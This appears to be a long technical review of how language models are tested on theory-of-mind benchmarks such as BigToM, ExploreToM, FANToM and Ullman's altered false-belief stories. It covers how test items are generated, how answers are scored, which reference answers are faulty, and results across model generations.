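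But deeper nesting doesn't necessarily make a question harder. In a one-round story without lies, the answer to a nested question is always where the object was when the first of the named characters left. Suppose Emma moves the pear to a suitcase and leaves, and then Charlotte leaves. Aiden moves it to a crate and leaves, and Isabella moves it to a chest. To find where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is, a model only needs to notice that Charlotte left before the other two, when the pear was in the suitcase. This rule works at any depth, which may help explain why, in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), reinforcement learning on questions up to the third order raised a tiny model's fourth-order score from 24% to 86%.

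Results on handwritten stories look very different. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories of about 200 words on subjects such as rivalry at work and marital infidelity. Each story has ten true-or-false statements about what characters think or feel and ten about facts. Street and colleagues count the reader's own mental state as the first order, so their sixth order is the fifth in the table. The figures are percentages of mental-state statements answered correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

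| Order of belief | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Second | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Third | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| Fourth | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| Fifth | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Street and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and adults at the deepest level, although they say GPT-4 performed better there. The figure for each order is based on only 14 statements, which the models answered under four variations of the prompt.

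The adult scores come from 29,259 people, who each judged one statement. Street and colleagues scored the majority's answer to each statement. A majority is usually right more often than its typical member, so the average adult was probably right less than 90% of the time. The comparison therefore probably understates how well GPT-4 did relative to the average adult.

GPT-4 scored 89% here and roughly 59% on HI-TOM, but the two results are compatible. HI-TOM has more answer options and requires tracking a list of moves exactly, whereas a reader of a story about infidelity can often judge what is plausible without working through every step. The models tested on either set are now well out of date.

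### Templates that a language model fills in

Generators with a fixed sentence for each action produce stiff stories, mostly about people moving objects. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, whose stories follow a template based on how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions cause one another. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each slot in the template. In one story, a barista named Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a jug with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. GPT-4 also wrote one sentence in which Noor notices the swap, another in which she doesn't, and what she would do in each case.

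A program then combined these sentences into different versions. The correct answer is almond milk if a version includes the sentence in which Noor sees the swap, and oat milk if it includes the one in which she doesn't. Some controls replace the swap with an event that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play. BigToM has 5,000 items, made up of 25 versions of each of 200 filled-in templates.

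Some questions ask what the character believes, some ask what the character will do, and others give the action and ask for the belief behind it. Gandhi and colleagues counted a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also got the true-belief version right. When the story didn't state the character's initial belief and the model saw no worked example, GPT-4 succeeded on 97% of the belief questions, 79% of the action questions and 40% of the questions that ask for the belief behind an action. People also found the last type difficult, with 82% correct on true-belief stories and 72% on false-belief ones, because an action doesn't always reveal what someone knows.

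BigToM made the stories more varied, but it states whether the character noticed the change. It therefore tests whether a model can infer what follows from seeing or not seeing the change, but not whether it can work out who saw it. It also has no second-order questions.

Another objection is that GPT-4 took a test it had written. Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 write a second set of items. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did. This is good evidence that GPT-4 didn't benefit from having written the items, but it doesn't rule out a bias that language models share, such as a preference for certain plots.

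### Searching for stories that a model fails

ExploreToM goes back to computing characters' beliefs but allows many more kinds of event. Besides moving between rooms, characters can carry objects to another room, change an object's state, and talk in private or in front of everyone. Salting an apple and poisoning it both count as changing its state, and a language model supplies these details so the programmer doesn't have to code each one. The program can also add a secret observer to an event or have a character miss it, for instance because they are looking at a phone. SymbolicToM, Sclar's earlier belief tracker, couldn't handle secret observers.

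Random combinations of these actions would make a poor test. Sclar and colleagues generated 1,000 random stories using only entering, leaving and moving objects between containers. With two characters and two moves, 13% of the stories had at least one question whose answer depended on which character it was about. With four characters and four moves, 32% did. In the rest, a model could ignore the differences between characters. Fewer than 9% of questions had an answer that differed from the actual state of the world.

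ExploreToM therefore builds stories three actions at a time and looks for ones that a chosen model gets wrong, using a standard search method called A\*. It gives each partial story a score f = g + h, where lower is better:

- g is the proportion of first-order questions about the story so far that the model answers correctly.
- h is 0.1 × (1 − r), where r is the proportion of 50 random continuations that meet the tester's requirements, such as the number of people and moves.

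If the model answers 30% of the questions correctly and 20 of the 50 continuations meet the requirements, then f = 0.3 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36. The search continues from the most promising partial stories and evaluates up to 50 partial stories for each finished one.

The table gives accuracy on first-order questions for some of the resulting sets. ExploreToM built each set to be difficult for the model tested on it. In all the stories, characters also enter and leave rooms.

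| Other events in the stories | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between containers and between rooms | 9% | 11% |
| Moving objects between containers, with secret observers and distracted characters | 25% | 0% |
| Changing an object's state | 25% | 27% |
| Private conversations | 77% | 75% |

The 9% and 0% are each model's lowest score across 18 such sets. The search kept the stories GPT-4o failed, so its 9% score doesn't mean that it fails 91% of false-belief stories in general. Even a fairly good model would score poorly on stories selected this way. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its mistakes are random, and each story has four questions. It then has about a one in three chance of getting all four wrong in at least one of 50 stories.

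GPT-4o scored 61% on a random sample from all the sets built against it, including second-order questions that the search hadn't targeted. It scored 68% on the stories built against Llama and 74% on those built against Mixtral, a weaker model. These stories were also selected, so measuring an average failure rate would require stories chosen without regard to the model's answers.

Many of the failures had little to do with beliefs. About half the questions had the same answer whichever character they concerned, so a model only had to keep track of where things were. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions whose answer depended on the character. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models could not reliably track the state of the world, which they need to do before they can track beliefs about it.

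These results date from December 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. Testing a newer model fairly would require running the search again with that model as the target, since models tend to do somewhat better on stories designed to be hard for a different model.

### Training on the stories

Sclar and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 79,700 questions about ExploreToM stories. They then gave it other tests.

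| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| HI-TOM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| FANToM, which uses long conversations | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The biggest gains were on ToMi and HI-TOM, whose stories use mostly the same kinds of events as the training stories. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on FANToM to length, because its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and their training texts had at most 300. They may be right, but the model could also have learned little beyond how generated stories work. Accuracy on ToMi was highest when every training story had at least one question whose answer depended on the character.

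### CogToM's 46 tasks

All these sets cover only a few of the tests that psychologists use. In January 2026, Tong and colleagues published CogToM, which has 8,513 items in Chinese and English on emotions, desires, intentions, perception, knowledge, belief and non-literal language. People wrote five to ten examples for each task, and GPT-5.1 generated more without a belief tracker. Pairs of graduate students then answered the items independently, and the team revised or dropped those that the students flagged or answered differently from GPT-5.1.

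GPT-5.1 could not expand two of the tasks. One is about what a speaker's choice of words implies about a quantity. GPT-5.1 wrote usable stories for it but unsuitable numbers, which the researchers replaced by hand. The other is about how a scene looks from someone else's position. GPT-5.1 couldn't reproduce the structure of the five existing examples, so a script put new nouns into them.

Llama 2 models from 2023 scored 45% to 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80%. Scores also varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether a model can infer what people know from what they have seen, a skill children master early. On perception tasks, the median score across models was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the human annotators agreed on every answer.

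Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that what is easy for people can be hard for language models. The low perception scores call for some caution, though, because the models had to reply with just a letter and no working, which is a handicap in a spatial puzzle. The script's nouns also added very little variety, so a model that misunderstood one of the five original scenes would probably get every copy of it wrong.

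### Finding faulty items

A computed label can be wrong if the text that the model reads doesn't match the program's record. A person answered 100 questions about ExploreToM's bare lists of events and agreed with the reference answer on 99. On stories rewritten by a language model as natural prose, agreement fell to 89%, probably because the rewriting introduced ambiguities. Sclar and colleagues therefore used the bare lists for testing and kept the prose for training.

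Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of BigToM items contain errors of common sense. Yet three of the five extra examples they print have something wrong with them:

- Rashid, a hiker, fails to notice a dense fog that has reduced visibility on his trail.
- Naveen's story is a control in which a street musician replaces a power cut, but the question still asks whether he thinks the power cut has cooled his oven.
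- Azola is expecting a book. The wind blows the package off her doorstep, a neighbour replaces it with one containing a scarf, and she "retrieves the original package with the book". The question is whether she believes the package contains the book or a scarf, and the reference answer is the scarf.

Azola's answer makes sense only if "the package" means the one now on her doorstep, but most readers would take it to mean the one she has just picked up. Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but a reviewer who checks only whether an item follows the template can easily miss these faults.

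A check by hand can go like this:

1. Draw stories at random from every combination of story type and question type, so that rare combinations are included.
2. Hide the reference answers and have two people answer separately from the text alone, with the option of saying that the story doesn't settle the question.
3. Trace each disagreement to the belief tracker, the prose or the question, and correct it there, because a faulty template repeats its mistake in every story made from it.
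4. Generate the stories again and check a new sample.

If 100 independently drawn items are all sound, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Several questions about one story are weaker evidence than the same number about different stories, because questions about the same story often share a fault. ExploreToM's 100 questions on bare event lists came from only 12 stories.

The error rate also means a higher score doesn't always show better understanding. If 11% of the labels are wrong, a model that understood every story would score about 89%, and one that scored 97% would have to reproduce many of the generator's mistakes.

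## Asking the question and scoring the answer

Once a tester has a sound story and a reference answer, they must get an answer from the model. The table gives four ways to do this for the story in which Mei moves Ravi's folder from the drawer to the cabinet while he is away.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing probabilities | The text stops at "Ravi thinks the folder is in the", and the tester compares the probabilities of "drawer" and "cabinet" | The model can't work anything out before answering |
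| Multiple choice | The model picks one of the listed answers | It may guess, or the options may give the answer away |
| Free text | The model writes an answer in its own words | Somebody or something has to judge the answer |
| Free text after written reasoning | The model writes out steps and then answers | The steps and the answer may disagree |

### What log odds measure

The difference described earlier, here log p(drawer) − log p(cabinet), is called the log odds. It is positive when the model gives the drawer a higher probability than the cabinet. A tester can count how often the sign is correct, or measure how much the log odds change between a false-belief story and its true-belief control. The two measures can disagree, as in these invented figures.

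| | False belief: drawer, cabinet | Log odds | True belief: drawer, cabinet | Log odds | Shift | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30, 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 1 of 2 |
| Model B | 0.26, 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.24, 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 2 of 2 |

Model A responds much more strongly to whether Ravi saw the move, but it favours the drawer so strongly that it gets the true-belief story wrong. Model B hardly responds to whether he saw the move, yet gets both stories right. Both accuracy and the strength of this response are worth reporting, because accuracy alone would make B look better at tracking beliefs.

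Log odds also depend only on the two chosen words. If "drawer" has a probability of 0.0003 and "cabinet" 0.0001, the result is the same 1.10, although the model gives almost all the probability to other words. Scores can also be wrong for words that begin other words, because models process text in pieces. Suppose a model gives the piece "cup" a probability of 0.4 but follows it with "board" three-quarters of the time. The word "cup" then has a probability of only 0.1. Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected for this by counting only the probability that the word ends there.

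A high probability also does not mean that an answer is right. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model built to choose among listed options and give each one a probability. When Jev gave its choice a probability of at least 0.9, it was wrong 1.8% of the time on one set of theory-of-mind questions and 34.9% of the time on another.

### Forty-one models on the same passages

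Two studies from 2026 used log odds or the underlying probabilities to test open-weight models on the 192 passages that Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote in 2022. One of them, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), tested 41 models from five families. For each model, the study checked whether the log odds varied with whether the character saw the move, after controlling for other differences between passages. It found this effect in 14 models, always in the right direction.

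The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, gave the correct place the higher probability in 74.5% of passages. The average across models was 56.4%, and the people in the 2022 study scored 82.7%. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points. The amount of training text made no significant difference after controlling for model size.

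In a supplementary test of seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, all seven were sensitive to what the character saw, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. The lowest score is close to guessing, so a model can be sensitive to what the character saw and still often answer incorrectly.

Developers train chat models to answer questions rather than complete sentences, so Trott and colleagues put the passages to 21 such models as questions, in the format each was trained on. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% with unfinished sentences to 62% with questions, and the best models did not improve. Asking a question instead made little difference, at least for these models.

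### How "thinks" changes the answer

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families. The larger models did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones. Much of this pattern was due to the wording of the last sentence, which was either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The correct location is the same for both wordings.

The table shows how often four sizes of OLMo 2 favoured the object's original place. Each percentage is based on 48 passages and recalculated from the accuracy scores at the end of the models' main training run. A perfect model would score 100 on false belief and 0 on true belief.

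| Parameters | "Thinks": false belief | "Thinks": true belief | "Goes to get": false belief | "Goes to get": true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 56 | 31 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 81 | 54 | 10 |
| 32 billion | 98 | 65 | 83 | 25 |

When passages ended in "thinks", the 13-billion model favoured the original place in 94% of the false-belief passages, where that answer is correct, but also in 81% of the passages where the character had watched the move. A tester who used only the false-belief passages could wrongly conclude that the model had mastered the task. With "goes to get", the 7-billion model almost always named the object's current place. The largest model separated the two conditions best, by 33 points with "thinks" and 58 with "goes to get". Greater size therefore brought some real sensitivity to what the character saw, but also a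 stronger tendency to favour the original place.

The 13-billion-parameter model averages 64% over all four conditions, well below the 74.5% that Trott and colleagues report for that size. They tested the finished model, and the two studies calculated word probabilities differently, which may explain the gap.

Both studies trace the effect of "thinks" to its ordinary use. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" hints that Alex may be wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. A model trained on a lot of text could learn that what follows "thinks" is often false, and so favour the place where the object isn't. This bias improves its answers on false-belief passages but worsens them on true-belief ones. The explanation resembles Schidelko and Rakoczy's view that children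 fail true-belief stories because the question itself suggests a mistake.

People show the effect too. When Trott and colleagues reanalysed the human answers, the odds of naming the original place were nearly three times as high after "thinks". That effect was in the middle of the range for the 41 models, but people responded more strongly than any of the models to whether the character had seen the move. A model that leans towards attributing a false belief after "thinks" is therefore responding much as people do, and the lean alone is not evidence that it can't track beliefs.

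### Adding and removing "thinks" inside a model

To test whether "thinks" was causing the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of passages that differ only in whether they end with "thinks" or "goes to get".
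2. Subtract the numbers for the "goes to get" version from those for the "thinks" version, at the last piece of text. The result is a "think vector".
3. Run the model on a passage from a story that played no part in making the vector, and add the vector to one of its middle layers or subtract it.
4. Check whether the answers change.

The table gives the effect on accuracy at the layers where the change worked best.

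| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | Higher | Lower |
| False belief, "thinks" | Lower | Lower |
| True belief, "goes to get" | Lower | Higher |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | Higher |

If the vector pushes the model towards the original place, adding it should raise accuracy on false-belief passages and lower it on true-belief ones, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Most of the results fit, except that adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best on those passages and that the extra push disrupted it.

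This is good evidence that whatever distinguishes the two endings inside the model affects its answers. It is weaker evidence for the linguistic account, because the endings differ in more than the hint that someone is mistaken, with one describing a state of mind and the other an action. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two verbs and propose trying others, such as "believe" and "assume". Comparing "thinks" with "is sure" would also help, since both describe a state of mind.

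Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that training models to reason strengthened the effect of the wording. But they measured the probabilities immediately after the passage, so those models could not write out the steps they were trained to write. The finding therefore gives little evidence of how they would perform in normal use.

All the models in both studies are far weaker than the leading ones. They came out by the end of 2025, the largest has 72 billion parameters, and Trott and colleagues say the best closed models might well do better. Researchers can search the training text of OLMo 2, which both studies included, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no copy of the passages there. For any model, a test should include both wordings and report the results for each separately.

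### Multiple choice and free text

Multiple-choice answers are simple to score, and the format works for closed models. The drawback is that the options can help a model answer correctly without following the story. If a question offers "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever" and "Kailey does not know the breed", a model that always picks "does not know" will do well on stories in which people miss things. Models also sometimes return something that isn't one of the options. Chung and colleagues count such replies as errors, which is reasonable for a product but doesn't separate wrong choices from invalid replies. In one of their experiments, Jev and GPT-5.6-Luna chose correctly about equally often (78.2% and 77.6%), but 7.5% of Jev's replies were invalid or failed, compared with less than 0.1% of Luna's.

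Free text removes the hints, but scoring it can mislead. *FANToM*, a set of test conversations, originally used a program to measure whether a free-text answer was closer in meaning to the correct belief or to the incorrect one. By that measure, Falcon 40B, an open-weight model from 2023, scored 72.1% when it wrote out its reasoning, and GPT-4 scored 66.7%. But Falcon's answers shared far fewer words with the reference answers than GPT-4's did. Nonsense, such as a character's name repeated many times, can score as closer to the correct answer by chance, so the researchers also required a high word-overlap score.

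A written explanation shows the tester more than an answer alone, including whether the model changes its answer. De Haan and colleagues gave Claude, with its reasoning switched off, a story in which Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Asked what Jake believes is in the box, Claude answered shoes. Asked "Why?", it changed its answer, explaining that Jake had just put the toys in. They gave it one point out of two. A tester who recorded only the first answer would have given it none, and one who asked a follow-up question only after wrong answers would have inflated the score. Testers who use a follow-up question should ask it after every answer.

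A correct explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Chung and colleagues had eight models choose from a list of paired answers and reasons. Every model was more likely to pick the right reason with a wrong answer than the right answer with a wrong reason. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 23.8% and 13.0%. Scoring the answer and the explanation separately is therefore safer than accepting a wrong answer because its explanation is good.

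De Haan and colleagues found that OpenAI's summaries of GPT-5's reasoning left out most of it, so they had to ask GPT-5 to explain its answers afterwards. Testers also can't turn off the randomness in many reasoning models' output. A single answer from such a model may not be typical, so the tester should ask each question several times and report how much the answers vary.

### Several questions about one fact

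*FANToM* (2023) tests whether a model's answers stay consistent when the question changes form. An early OpenAI model wrote its 256 conversations, in which people leave for a coffee or a phone call and then come back. In one, Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever while Kailey is out getting coffee. The benchmark includes six types of question about each fact shared while someone is away.

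| Type | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free text | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
| Belief, two options | The same question | She doesn't know |
| Who can answer, as a list | Who knows the correct answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who can answer, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
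| Who has the information, as a list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who has the information, yes or no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

All six types of question depend on who heard the remark about the dog. Under the strict score, a model gets credit only if it answers every question about the fact correctly, including the yes-or-no questions for each character. The usual version of this score leaves out the free-text question, and a stricter version includes it.

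The next table gives the 2023 results when GPT-4 saw only the relevant part of each conversation. The yes-or-no figures are F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to think step by step | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, free text | 65.3 | 66.7 | Not asked |
| Belief, two options | 73.3 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
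| Who can answer, list | 37.8 | 51.1 | 90.6 |
| Who can answer, yes or no | 85.9 | 88.5 | Not asked |
| Who has the information, list | 36.4 | 63.6 | 90.6 |
| Who has the information, yes or no | 90.3 | 92.1 | Not asked |
| Strict score, without free text | 12.3 | 26.6 | 87.5 |

In June 2023, GPT-4 had the highest strict score, 12.3%, of any model that answered directly and hadn't been trained on the conversations. In October, the same version scored only 4.1%, so testers should record the test date as well as the model's name.

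The strict score shows that GPT-4 often got one form of the question right and another wrong for the same fact. For 28.6% of facts, it correctly answered both questions about who could answer, and for 29.0% it correctly answered both about who had the information. If these successes had fallen on the same facts as far as possible, its strict score would have been close to 29%, but it was less than half that. People's mistakes fell mostly on the same facts, and their strict score was only three points below their lowest separate score.

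*FANToM* describes a model that answers some question forms correctly and fails others as having an "illusory" theory of mind. But the failures may have causes other than poor belief tracking, because listing every person who knows something is hard when a nearly correct list gets no credit. Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model than GPT-4, reached a strict score of 53.7% after training on other conversations from the same set. It may have learned to track who knew what better than GPT-4 could, but it seems more likely that much of the difficulty lay in the format and in patterns that training could teach.

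Averages over single questions are much higher than strict scores and measure something different. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues reported that a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 chose the right option for 77.6% of the two-option questions they selected from these conversations. A slightly older version had a strict score of 0.1% in the original study. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports an average of 80.0% for GPT-4o with the help of a method that keeps track of events. It compares this with 87.5% for people, which it also describes as an average over questions. But 87.5% is people's strict score in the original study, so the comparison makes GPT-4o look closer to people than it was.

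### The 2026 rerun

In 2026, Lukas Frei tested newer models on 174 of the 870 sets of questions, chosen to keep the original mix of conversation lengths and types of belief. GPT-5.5 had a strict score of 67.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

This is a large improvement on 12.3%, although the two figures are not quite comparable. Frei graded the answers with a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, instead of the original programs, which may have marked some correct answers as wrong. If the newer models reasoned before answering, GPT-4's 26.6% with written reasoning is a fairer starting point. Neither difference is likely to account for a gain of 40 points or more.

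The newer models still did much better on two-option belief questions than on lists. Frei describes two kinds of error:

- **Treating a latecomer as informed.** Josue tells the group how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story.
- **Demanding explicit confirmation.** Tatianna tells a group how she uses her own difficulties to help others, and Jada replies approvingly in front of Cash. GPT-5.5 would not credit Cash with the matching belief, because nobody in the conversation had stated it. Errors like this make a model's lists too short.

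The first is an ordinary failure of belief tracking, while the second is more like GPT-4's caution on the faux pas test. The second is also a change from 2023, when models more often listed people who didn't know something than left out people who did.

In the newest result on these conversations, Chung and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Luna scored 72.2%, below GPT-3.5's 77.6%. The result looks worse mostly because the models had to reply with the label of an option, a restriction that may lower scores more for a newer model whose strength is reasoning than for an older one. Neither study includes the flagship models released in autumn 2026, so these figures all describe the previous generation.

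### Disputed reference answers

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test. In one conversation from the rerun, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. The reference answer is that he thinks she is unaware of it, because she wasn't there when he described it. The model gave an arguably better answer, that he thinks she knows because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. A reader pointed out that a model might be tracking who Collin takes people to be, not who heard what. Frei agreed and suggested that tests should also evaluate the reasoning behind an answer.

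The original study includes another example with a doubtful reference answer. While Gina is away, Anna says that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna mentions that she likes upbeat songs when exercising. The reference answer is that Gina believes Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. Gina might believe that, but she might equally have no idea how Anna got through the hard workouts. This matters little when the question offers two options, because the other option is the remark Gina missed. When the answer is free text, a grader could mark "Gina doesn't know" wrong even though it is sensible.

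*Mind Your Theory* (2024) objects to the wording of some of these questions. Asking what a person believes about something implies that they have a belief about it, but the intended answer to these questions is that they have none.

Crowdworkers checked the two-option belief answers before the set came out, and the researchers removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong. Such checks don't catch everything, and faults in other tests have also survived for years. In 2026, Chung and colleagues dropped 50 questions from BigToM because the stories left out an event that the reference answers depended on.

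A strict score makes these problems worse, because one bad reference answer makes the model fail the whole set. Before concluding that a model has made a mistake, a tester should read a sample of its failures without knowing the reference answers and count how many of the model's answers are defensible. The tester should report that count next to the score.

An alternative is to score the steps that lead to the answer. In *OmniToM*, models label the beliefs in a story one by one, including whose belief each one is about and who has access to the information. GPT-5 got 82.9% of the labels right overall but only 66.9% of those on access. Scoring each label shows where a model goes wrong, which a single final answer can't. But like final answers, the labels have to be checked against reference answers that people can dispute.

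### People, graders and separate scores

People's 87.5% comes from 11 computer science students, who got 28 of 32 sets right, with one student answering each set. With so few sets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%, so GPT-5.5 is probably behind people, but the size of the gap is unclear. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which gave them fewer chances to fail a set. A better comparison would have several people answer every set in full, with the same text and instructions as the model. The tester should also decide in advance whose answers to exclude, because exclusions greatly changed people's accuracy in the 2022 study of the 192 passages.

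Using a language model as the grader is cheap and handles free text better than measuring similarity does, but its mistakes compound under strict scoring. If a grader misjudges 3% of answers and each set has six, a model that made no mistakes would get a strict score of about 0.97⁶, or 83%, which is below the students' score. The grader should therefore see the reference answer but not the model's name, and a person should grade a few hundred of the same answers to measure how often the two disagree. Lists and yes-or-no answers usually don't need a model grader.

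Researchers should report false-belief and true-belief scores separately, as *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) does. According to de Haan and colleagues, that study linked greater reasoning effort to worse performance on true-belief questions, although OpenAI's o1 seems to be an exception. A combined average can hide such a decline. For example, OLMo 2's average on the 192 passages rose from 57% at 7 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, while its true-belief score fell from 84% to 55%.

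Scores on control questions need the same treatment. Across nine tests, Chung and colleagues found that Jev scored 73.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 71.6%. With the tests' own control questions excluded, GPT-3.5 scored higher, at 70.9% to Jev's 69.1%.

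## Altering scenarios to detect surface matching

A model that has read many Sally-Anne stories could answer a new one just by recognising its outline. An altered scenario keeps most of the familiar wording but changes a detail that decides what the character believes. In the office story, the cabinet could have a glass door, and Ravi could look through it when he comes back. Mei has still moved the folder while he was away, so a model that relies on the outline will answer that he thinks the folder is in the drawer. The correct answer is now the cabinet, because he can see the folder there.

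The opposite test changes the wording but keeps every detail that affects the answer. Ravi's folder could become a nurse's stethoscope, or the sentences could be longer, and the answer should stay the same. A model has to pass both tests, because one that always names the first place will pass this test, and one that switches its answer whenever a story looks odd will get many altered scenarios right.

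In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (February 2023), Ullman argued that failures on altered scenarios should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine gets 100 multiplications like 5 × 5 right and then fails on 213 × 261. Nobody should report that it multiplies with 99% accuracy, because the failure suggests that it has memorised a table. The analogy holds only if the altered story requires the same ability as the original and nothing else, and much of the later debate has been about whether the altered stories meet that condition.

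### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman altered two stories from the first version of Kosinski's study, one in which Sam has a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and one in which Mark moves a cat from John's basket to a box. GPT-3.5, now long out of date, had answered both original stories correctly, giving "chocolate" a probability of 99% and "basket" 98%. The table shows how it completed "She believes that the bag is full of" and "John thinks that the cat is in the" after each change.

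| Alteration | What the story now says | Correct answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent bag | The bag is clear plastic | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Unreadable label | Sam cannot read | Unknown | Chocolate, 98% |
| Trusted informant | A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Own label | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
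| Transparent containers | The cat goes from a glass chest to a clear plastic box | Box | Chest, 94% |
| Plain view | The cat sits on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | Box | Basket, 97% |
| Trusted informant | Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him | Box | Basket, 97% |
| Other character | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket, 99% |

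GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers about the transparent bag. It said that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate, but when the prompt said that she was delighted to find the bag and loved eating what was in it, the model favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported chocolate here too, apparently because an extra space in his prompt raised "chocolate" to 53%. He had accidentally tested a change that should not affect the answer, and the model failed. In the cat story, the model still chose the glass chest when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room. It also answered wrongly when the containers were opaque and the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

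When the label is unreadable, neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate" is a good answer. Sam can't see into the bag and can't read, so she has no reason to believe it contains either one. The model's 98% confidence in "chocolate" is therefore a mistake, but a tester would also be wrong to score "popcorn" as correct.

The bag story leaves little doubt about what Sam believes, because her friend tells her what is in the bag and to ignore the label, and Sam believes her. The cat story is less clear. On the phone, Mark only tells John what he is going to do, and the story still ends with the original's statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader might be unsure whether to rely on the call or on that statement.

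When the cat sat in plain view, the model assigned a 74% probability to John looking in the basket, but 97% to him thinking the cat was there. The gap was wider for Mark, at 54% and 99%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues later found that the word "thinks" makes models more likely to choose the object's original location, which may explain part of the gap. The question about Mark is the best evidence of surface matching in the set. He put the cat in the box himself, so the model doesn't need to work out what anyone can see or whom they trust. A model that has learned that people in these stories look where the object isn't will give the same answer for Mark as for John.

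### Wider tests of the same changes

Eight stories are too few to measure how often a model fails. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's changes to all of Kosinski's original stories wherever they fitted, which gave 183 test items. On the transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of belief questions correctly in the original versions, 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who moved the object. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them. A score of zero is hard to attribute to chance, even though there were only about 13 altered stories of each kind on average.

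An older model, text-davinci-002, scored higher than GPT-4 on the three alterations where GPT-4 did worst, with 93.8% for the other character, 71.4% for plain view and 66.7% for transparent containers. It probably did not understand transparency better. The newer models had improved on ordinary false-belief stories, and a stronger tendency to name the original place would raise scores on those stories while lowering scores on the altered ones.

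A still simpler change is to keep the character in the room throughout. Shapira and colleagues gave ChatGPT a story in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal, who is in the same room, moves it to box B without anyone leaving. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move, a detail it had added from the usual plot.

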